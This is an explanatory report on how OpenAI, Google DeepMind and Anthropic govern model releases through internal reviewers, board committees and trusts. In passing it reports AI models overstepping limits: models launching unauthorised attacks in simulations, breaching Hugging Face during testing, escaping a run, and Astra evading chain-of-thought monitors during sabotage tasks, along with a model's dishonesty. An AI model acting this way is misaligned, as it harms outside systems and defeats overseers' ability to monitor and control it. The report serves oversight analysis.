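If the group objected and Altman gave way, this would be the best public example of internal review stopping a launch, but if everyone agreed from the start, it offers little evidence of what happens when they disagree. OpenAI could settle the question by stating who recommended what.

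The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also calls for some caution. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the previous one is useful, but it depends on how good the previous model was. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

### Google DeepMind's councils and its launch forum

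Google DeepMind divides similar work among several bodies whose names are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* calls the Responsibility and Safety Council the company's "longstanding internal review group". Google DeepMind (2025) presented the AGI Safety Council as part of preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of what human minds can do. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two more bodies, the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council.

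| Body | Members | What it considers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Research, projects and collaborations | Assesses them against Google's AI Principles and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by co-founder Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist | The safety of AGI | Advises |
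| Launch Review forum | Not named in the progress report | New models | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Makes recommendations to the board and management |

Only the Launch Review forum approves anything. If nobody at Google DeepMind can release a model without its approval, the forum can delay a release, which OpenAI's group cannot do. Google does not explain whether the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can overrule it. The forum's membership matters just as much. Safety reviewers who can refuse approval would constrain management, but the forum would provide no independent check if its members are the executives who would have made the decision anyway.

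The forum reviews models, and Google separately reviews the products built on them. This is sensible because the same model can do more harm in a browser that makes payments than in a chat window. For Gemini 3, Google published a report on how the model performed against Google's danger thresholds and why the company considered it safe to release. Google also obtained assessments from outside evaluators. Approvals like this one are easy to see, but if the forum rejected a model, outsiders would probably never know unless Google announced it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

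The Responsibility and Safety Council can act earlier, when a project or partnership is still a proposal and is easier to change. It judges proposals by Google's AI Principles, which Google revised in 2025, so management can change the standard as well as ignore the advice. The AGI Futures Council is even further from any launch, but some of its members sit on Alphabet's board, so concerns raised in the council reach directors without passing through several layers of management.

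Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. In a short summary added to a post about the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) emphasises new "tracked capability levels". These are meant to pick up less extreme risks sooner than the existing critical levels do, which should give reviewers more warning. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the update overall but calls its governance section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. An outsider can learn more about who can stop a Gemini release from the progress report's sentence on the forum that approves releases than from the framework.

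### The case for insiders, and the objection to it

Internal reviewers know the models and can read the raw results, ask the engineer who ran a test what went wrong, and recognise when a good score comes from a bad test. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, under which the chair coordinates directly with the company's leaders. Even that would have been too slow for the escape of 20 September, when useful decisions had to be made within minutes or hours. Responding that fast requires staff and software with standing permission to shut down a run, and a review group can help most by making sure beforehand that they have this permission.

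Access looks like internal reviewers' most secure advantage, but it depends on where a company places them. In late August 2026, news came out that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. The team's work includes assessing whether Gemini could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the move puts the team closer to Google's lobbying, and that people inside the company feared for its independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that staff also worried about losing access to the developers. King replied that the team would keep its access and headcount.

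Separating reviewers from the managers who build the models is reasonable in itself, since auditors usually want that kind of distance. But the head of a lobbying operation has a strong interest in how a company's risks look to governments, so the team may have exchanged one conflict of interest for another. It will also depend on a promise for access that it used to get by working in the same organisation.

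The main objection to insiders is that they answer to the people they review. OpenAI's leadership decides each year whether to keep the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and controls the resources for the work they recommend. Even without a threat, a member who objects to three launches in a row can guess that they will lose their seat. Executives who prefer agreeable colleagues can also appoint them from the start.

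Direct evidence for this is thin because the group's advice is private. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google in 2026, offers a partial example. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, discusses Turner's account of trying and failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. This shows that an informed employee can lose an argument with management, but it would be more useful to know whether the Responsibility and Safety Council, whose job includes reviewing collaborations, examined the agreement and what it advised.

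California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce better evidence. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Safety Advisory Group existed the whole time, so if the allegations are right, either the group did not hear about the problems, it underestimated them, or leaders did not act on its warnings. Each failure would call for a different remedy, and the group's records, which OpenAI has promised to keep, should show which occurred.

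Internal reviewers seem most useful when executives want to know the truth about a model and would act on it. They find more than outsiders do and can suggest fixes as well as raise objections. They are a poor safeguard when the evidence is clear and the chief executive wants to launch regardless, because they lack the authority to stop the launch.

Internal review groups may also be losing their advantage in knowledge over outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with engineers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If the access is as deep as OpenAI describes, executives will find it harder to dismiss outside critics for not having seen the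 evidence.

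## A board committee that can delay a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, the Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch that OpenAI's chief executive wants, which neither the company's outside advisers nor its internal reviewers can do. Its chair has testified that it twice asked for delays. OpenAI has not said publicly which models it delayed, for how long or why.

### From advisory group to legal agreement

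OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, its chief executive, as one of the members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. One of its first jobs was a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes, so Altman was helping to review processes he was responsible for.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that, as a result of that review, the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

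Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee would also approve a new safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria" for launches. It could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with a safety concern, but OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". It is unclear from that wording whether the committee's four directors could delay a model that the rest of the board wanted to launch. The committee had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for the o1 model, though OpenAI did not say whether the committee had asked for any changes.

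OpenAI's restructuring then put the committee's future in doubt. The company's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both negotiated conditions before agreeing not to object to the restructuring. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and OpenAI signed a similar agreement with California in October 2025. Under both agreements, the committee stayed with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, rather than moving to the new company.

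Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent). He is probably right, but the agreements also made those powers harder to take away. OpenAI's board could previously have rewritten them at will. Now OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI only has to give notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but removing the power to halt releases would presumably breach the agreement.

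### What the committee may do

The agreement with the California Attorney General lets the committee oversee safety and security practices in both developing and deploying models, so its members can examine how OpenAI trains and tests a model well before a proposed release.

The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is normally stronger than a veto. If the company needs approval, directors who are still reading the evidence can delay a launch by doing nothing. If the committee has only a veto, the company can go ahead unless the directors object in time. The difference matters a good deal for part-time directors. The word "effective" makes it hard to tell which power the committee has. The agreement adds that the right should be "consistent with current practice"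 before the restructuring, but OpenAI has not published a description of that practice.

The committee can require safeguards or a halt even for a model that crosses no risk threshold, so it could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty. Kolter described the committee's concerns broadly to the Associated Press, including chatbots' effects on people's mental health. If its authority extends that far, the committee could also have blocked the plan for erotic chat, which OpenAI's wellbeing council could only oppose.

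Whether the committee could stop a training run is less clear. The strongest measure the agreement names is halting the release of a model or system, but OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during testing. An order to shut down an unsafe test seems to count as a "mitigation measure", though a company lawyer could argue that the words "up to and including" a halt to releases set the limit. The contract on the approval right may settle this.

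On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only the mission. If a month's delay would cost stockholders a billion dollars but give engineers time to repair a weak monitor, the directors cannot take that loss into account.

In practice, the rule may exclude less than this suggests. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe an early release serves it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Directors who agree could approve a risky launch without mentioning money. The rule also applies only to directors, not to the managers who choose the launch date and prepare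 the evidence.

### The terms OpenAI has not published

The California agreement refers to a written consent of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, for the committee's full list of authorities. OpenAI has not published that consent, the contract on the approval right, or the agreement under which the company supplies the nonprofit with staff and services. The attorney general's office must receive the approval contract and any material amendments, so at least one outside body can check that contract.

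Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the consent and the relevant contract language. The group notes that OpenAI has not confirmed that the approval right is still in place, and wants to know whether the right will survive the company's planned stock market listing, which OpenAI's chief financial officer expects in 2027 or sooner.

The missing definitions affect decisions. OpenAI made a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed it. The committee may have had no say if "safety and security" covers only the technical behaviour of models, but the contract was an obvious thing to review if the term also covers what customers do with them. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep parts of these documents private, but a definition of the committee's remit seems unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor.

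### Two requests for a delay

When the attorneys general announced their agreements, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, but he declined to say because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

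On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its leaders. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk accused them of letting the for-profit arm overshadow the nonprofit mission. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which Kolter recalled two times when the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

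This is fairly good evidence that the delays happened. Kolter was testifying in court about events he knew at first hand, and OpenAI's records could have contradicted him. But the testimony also suited OpenAI, because a nonprofit committee that holds up products helps rebut Musk's accusation. The jury sided with OpenAI, though we can't infer from the verdict what the jurors thought of the committee. "Sort of formally" could mean anything from a recorded vote to a firm email.

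Weissman's claim that there was no evidence no longer holds. But the delays do not show that the committee can prevail when management disagrees, since by Kolter's account there was no disagreement. He also spoke of *requesting* delays, while the agreement lets the committee *require* safeguards. Managers may have agreed quickly because they knew the committee could follow a request with an order, or because they were already considering a delay.

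The delays caused by questions may be the more informative ones. If a launch waits while the committee gets its data, the company is treating the committee's review as mandatory. No written rule gives the Safety Advisory Group's review that protection. A less flattering possibility is that the company kept bringing the committee incomplete evidence.

The dates of both requests would help a lot in judging how much authority the committee has. If both came before October 2025, there is no known example yet of a formal request under the agreements with the attorneys general. The length of each delay matters too, because a two-month wait while a competitor wins its customers hurts the company far more than a three-day wait for a test report. The reasons for the requests would show whether the committee found problems that managers had missed. It would also help to know what the company did during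 each delay, and whether anyone checked the result before launch.

Even the number two is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. It might mean that most models were ready for release when they reached the committee, or that the committee rarely objects. OpenAI could publish most of this information for older models at little risk.

### What did the committee do about GPT-6 Astra?

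GPT-6 Astra would have been a good test of the committee because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and the framework had no safeguards ready for it.

*Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, says OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra did not try in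 any.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough and released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

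OpenAI answered that monitoring is only a second layer of protection, that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI is using tests of the model's good behaviour to excuse a weakness in the system meant to catch bad behaviour. An oversight committee should question this kind of reasoning.

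Neither post mentions the committee. A TechCrunch report relayed by Internetua says it has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. This describes the committee's authority but not what it did. According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about his views.

The committee evidently did not prevent the release. It may have caused some of the weeks of delay, attached conditions, or simply heard a briefing and agreed. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders had to brief it on a release this important, so its members probably knew something about it. The public evidence does not support a firmer conclusion, so Astra cannot be counted as a third known use of the committee's power.

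Because of the gap in the framework, the committee had no standard agreed in advance to hold OpenAI to over Astra. It could have pressed for one a year earlier, since OpenAI had given it the job of approving launch criteria and had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. By September 2026 the framework was 17 months old and still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, as Not For Private Gain points out. Perhaps the committee did press for a standard, and OpenAI was slow.

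### Whether an unused veto still matters

Counting delays can greatly understate the effect of a veto. A product manager who has lost two weeks to a request for data will collect the data earlier next time, so the committee might cause fewer delays as it becomes more effective. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. It could play that role while rarely stopping a release.

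A committee might cause few delays because it never objects or because staff anticipate its objections. To find out which, one would have to look at what staff do before a review. They might add a test because the committee asked about it last time, leave room in the schedule for questions, or drop a launch they do not expect to get through. Kolter's account of repeated requests for data makes some influence of this kind plausible.

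But OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. Staff who expected the committee to ask how dangerous tests were monitored would presumably have switched the monitors on. The committee may have had strong influence over launches, which it reviewed regularly, and weak influence over testing, which it may not have reviewed regularly.

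A veto affects behaviour only if people believe the committee would use it. Two delays without pushback give OpenAI's staff some reason to take the committee's questions seriously, but less reason to think it would block a launch Altman was determined to make.

### The critics, the lawsuit and the missing report

Some of the committee's critics have expressed mixed views of the agreements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but still contrary to the nonprofit's mission. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press at the time that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or just words on paper.

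Ten months later Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment. The group found Kolter's testimony encouraging but saw signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as independently as the agreements intended. It also doubted that part-time directors without dedicated staff could do the job. *OpenAI Report Card*, which other critics published a year after the agreements, is harsher. It says the committee "technically exists on paper" and repeats the doubt about part-time directors. That doubt is fair, but the quoted phrase goes too far, because the committee has delayed models.

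Not For Private Gain also objects to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's. Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The remark is weak evidence of how he sees the nonprofit's committee, which is supposed to check the company's safety work, because he was answering a question about staff for safety research.

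OpenAI's public replies have mostly been about its people and technical safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. When it appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the committee on 9 September, six days after Astra's release, it said governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The company has promised more isolated test environments and more spending on catching misbehaviour. These measures may be good, but they do not answer the critics' question about when and how the committee has used its authority.

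Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about a year after his office signed the California agreement. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. The allegations are unproven, but the suit suggests Bonta does not think the oversight he negotiated was enough. The case could lead to the disclosure of documents from the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

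The California agreement requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when the committee had delayed releases or required safeguards. The agreement was a year old by late October 2026, but no such report seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI could argue that the agreement sets no exact date for the report.

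The report may not settle much, because the company will write it. The Fletcher School notes that the board of a public benefit corporation also decides how to weigh the interests the company serves, so the board has wide discretion to describe its own record as progress. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For the committee, that would mean publishing the dates of its two requests, the models involved, and what OpenAI changed before releasing them.

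## Trustees who elect the directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot stop a model's release. It has to work through the directors it elects. The trustees therefore depend on having chosen directors who share their view of a risk, or who at least want to keep their seats.

In November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman and the company took him back five days later, investors began asking how much the trust's power to elect directors could matter. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said more narrowly that the trust could not remove the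 chief executive or any other employee, even once it had appointed three of the five directors. But those three directors could presumably have dismissed the chief executive themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible, and on the 2023 design that seems right. The structure Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing in November 2026 makes a repeat much less likely.

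### A trust with one share

Trustees usually manage a trust for particular people, but Anthropic's is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated aim, which mirrors the company's own. They must ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a public benefit corporation, but they do not have to put safety first. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, who studied the governance of Anthropic and OpenAI, point out that the trustees and the directors they elect could always favour investors if they chose (Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). OpenAI's directors are not allowed to favour investors on safety and security matters.

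Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. The lawyers who designed the trust explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, whose interests the trust is partly meant to protect.

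The trust holds a single Class T share, which the five trustees vote as a unit. The share pays them nothing and they cannot sell it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trustees choose their own successors. They include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Because the share carries no economic rights, trustees neither lose money if a safety decision hurts the company nor gain any by doing the job well, so the arrangement relies heavily on their conscience and reputation.

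Besides votes, the share gave the trust a few protections. Under the charter in force in early 2026, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. It also could not change the number of directors without the trust's consent, unless it was adding seats and the trust elected at least half of the new ones. Without that rule, stockholders could have outvoted the trust's directors by creating more seats. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which seems too broad. The trust can refuse consent to some changes in its own position, but on ordinary business it has to work through directors.

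### From one seat to a majority

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Its share of the board was to grow after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, whichever came first. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it before the trustees gained a majority. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust was due its third seat once the company had raised $6 billion, a sum it soon passed. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust could elect four of them.

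The trustees were slow to use this power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, quotes a schedule under which the trust would elect three of five directors from that November. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees seem to have been entitled to elect a majority for well over a year before they did so.

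Even this majority may have included a senior member of the management it was supposed to oversee. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders, among the four directors the trust had appointed as of April. They list Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as elected by common stockholders. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed Liddell as the trust's appointee and Amodei as the stockholders' choice. If both accounts are right, the two swapped seats between April and October, and Amodei was part of the trust's first majority.

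A voting rule also limited what four directors could do. Certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, needed either the consent of a director chosen by investors or the votes of 61% of the board. Four of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors needed a fifth vote on those matters. The certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted around September 2026 no longer contains this rule, as loops points out.

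The trust's directors also held their majority only briefly. Jay Kreps, one of them, left the board on 22 May, and his seat was still empty in early October, leaving them with three of the six filled seats. The certificate gave the chief executive, Daniela's brother Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won any vote that split the board between the trust's directors and the rest. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat. They may have been looking for the right person or waiting for the listing, but they evidently did not think a working majority was urgent.

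### The board after the listing

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 and revised in November, sets out a different board. The trust still elects three directors on its own, and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Head Topics expects the founders to control that committee. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) likewise reports that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments.

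Suppose the chief executive plans to release a model and the trustees think its safeguards are too weak. The trust's three directors want a delay, and the three elected by other shareholders want to go ahead. The table assumes each director votes as the people who elected them would like, though real directors often don't.

| Situation | Vote for a delay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The seventh director agrees with the trust's three | 4–3 | The board orders a delay, and could replace the chief executive if he refused |
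| The seventh director sides with the other three | 3–4 | The release goes ahead, and the trust cannot replace the seventh director alone |
| The seventh agrees with the trust, but one of the trust's own three does not | 3–4 | The trust can replace its director and win a second vote, if there is time |
| The seventh seat is empty | 3–3 | The release goes ahead, because the motion to delay it has failed |

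The effect of the tie in the last row depends on which side needs a majority. A chief executive who already has authority to release models does not need the board's permission, so a tied vote leaves the decision standing. If a decision needed board approval, as a merger would, the trust's directors could normally block it with a tie. But if the chief executive's power to break ties survived the listing, the chief executive could use it to approve the decision.

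The founders can therefore gain from leaving the seventh seat empty, because their committee can keep refusing nominees while the chief executive continues to run the company. The trust's best response is to nominate someone so obviously suitable that refusing would look bad, but this gives the founders a good deal of influence over the choice.

The seventh director may be the most independent person on the board. The trustees cannot remove this director without the committee's consent, and the committee has no reported power to do so on its own. Both must also agree to the appointment, which favours a moderate candidate. A moderate director might well vote to delay a model if the evidence were clear, but might hesitate to join a dispute over an ambiguous test result.

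Fried told The New York Times that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. That is right if outside investors object to a costly safety decision that the founders support, since the changes would hardly matter then. But they matter a great deal if the trustees and founders disagree, because before the listing the trust could replace all four of its directors without anyone else's approval.

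### The founders' 50.1%

The seven co-founders hold their votes through a company called Founder LLC, which owns one Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*; Head Topics gives 51%, apparently by rounding. Public investors own Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the other 49.9%. The founders also own Class A shares, so their total voting power is somewhat higher than 50.1%. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, had reported in August that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

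Inside Founder LLC, each continuing founder has one vote, and the majority decides how to vote the whole share. Four people can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, even if the other three founders and every outside investor oppose them. Dario Amodei has only one of the seven votes. This spreads power more widely than a structure built around a single founder would, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the seven as a close-knit group that has stayed united since starting the company.

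Founder LLC can decide who fills the three seats that belong to other shareholders, but it cannot vote on the trust's directors. Holders of preferred stock used to elect one of those three seats, so outside investors have lost a director they chose themselves. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, told The New York Times that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves", a criticism that could also apply to the trustees.

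The trust's power over the board also helps the founders, because it allows one of them to sit on the nominating committee, which can refuse the trust's seventh director. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, treats a company as "controlled" when one holder can elect most of its directors, and excuses it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. It is using the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

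The result protects a cautious management well. If the founders want to hold back a profitable model, investors cannot vote them out, and the prospectus warns buyers that the company may make such decisions. It protects much less well against the founders. They have strong reasons to care about safety. They left OpenAI partly over it, and they have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which should make the share price matter less to them. But founders who sincerely believe that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to make AI safe could release a risky model for that reason alone.

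Once most of the founders have left and their Class F share is gone, directors will begin serving three-year terms in three groups, so shareholders will vote on only about a third of the seats in any year. Anthropic has also planned for losing the Class T share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is weak because the purpose leaves directors so much room to decide what benefits humanity.

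### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and deciding whether the evidence for a drug is good enough is reasonable preparation for judging a safety report.

The committee's powers are unclear. The board may have given it power to delay a release, or may only want it to study the evidence before the full board meets. An agreement with California protects the authority of OpenAI's committee, but no similar agreement with a regulator has been reported for this one. With only two members, the committee could also deadlock.

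By loops' count, the trust elected both men. If so, the trustees could remove either of them from the board, unless he holds the protected seventh seat. This would give the trust more influence over safety than its share of the votes suggests, because directors usually rely on colleagues who have read the evidence closely. A committee with no formal power would also have influence if the rest of the board listened to it.

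### Advice, and the release of Mythos

Anthropic says the trustees also advise its board and leadership, a role that requires no votes. Before the company releases a model, the trustees receive a Capability Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The company also consults them on changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, before the board approves them.

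This makes the trustees' power to appoint directors more useful, because trustees who never saw the test results could not tell whether their directors were asking good questions about those results. It does not let the trustees block a release or a policy change.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it would no longer pause work on a model that could be classed as dangerous if a competitor had released a comparable or better one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. The trustees should have been consulted on this change, but the public record does not show what they advised. They may have supported it, since a pause does little good if an equally dangerous model is already available. Or they may have objected and been overruled, as their directors did not yet have a majority.

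The best-known claim that the trustees influenced a release concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only a limited rollout. In an account attributed to the Financial Times, anonymous sources said that trustees had encouraged the company to limit the release. This is plausible because the trustees see safety reports before a release and would have had a chance to comment.

But "encouraged" could mean that the trustees talked management out of a general release, or that they agreed with executives who had already decided on a limited one. Only the first would show that the trust changed the outcome. Establishing which happened would require knowing what management was planning before the trustees spoke, and whether anyone in the company argued for a wider release. Anonymous insiders may also have wanted the trust to look effective. At most, Mythos is an example of successful advice, since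 nobody has reported that the trustees threatened to replace a director over it.

### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* set out the main argument against taking the trust seriously. If shareholders can change or abolish the trust whenever it becomes inconvenient, its power over the board lasts only as long as they tolerate it. Outsiders could not judge how easily shareholders could do this, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. The post described the schedule for electing a majority as reassuring, but still raised concerns about investors' power over the trust.

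Anthropic has confirmed the first premise since 2023. It said the supermajority of stockholders needed to override the trustees would grow as the trust gained board seats, but it did not give the figures.

Defenders of the trust have replied that nobody can take away its right to elect a majority of the board without its approval. This is true of the certificate of incorporation, where loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. But shareholders who could rewrite the trust could replace the people who vote the share without converting it. The power to rewrite the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October 2026.

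The new share structure changes who could use this power. If the agreement requires two-thirds of all votes and counts the founders' Class F share, outside investors, with at most 49.9%, could not reach that threshold without the founders. The founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the remaining votes, and their Class A shares would supply part of that. At an 85% threshold, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes. These thresholds are hypothetical, and the agreement might leave out the Class F share or count each class separately.

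If the Class F share does count, the original worry about investors is much weaker. A group of large shareholders could no longer end the trust for delaying a profitable model. Strategic business partners would have even less say, because the Class N shares meant mainly for them carry no ordinary votes. But the founders could block any attempt to end the trust and would already hold many of the votes needed to end it themselves, so the trust would depend on the tolerance of the people it most needs to be able to overrule.

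The trust still has some power. It can put three people on the board whom neither the founders nor investors chose, and can replace them at will. Those directors can demand information, argue in board meetings and create a record that a court might later read. If the founders abolished the trust during a dispute over safety, they would signal to employees, customers and governments that something was badly wrong. But the trust has no reliable way to win against united founders, and there is no public case of it trying.

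### Why investors might want trustees they can remove

Fried and Reiter think the power to remove the trustees, which they call a "kill switch", is a strength. Critics usually worry that constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own stock will lead people in the trustees' position to do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that people in that position can also do too much and defeat their own purpose.

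Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. This worked quietly for about 20 years. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which the directors opposed.

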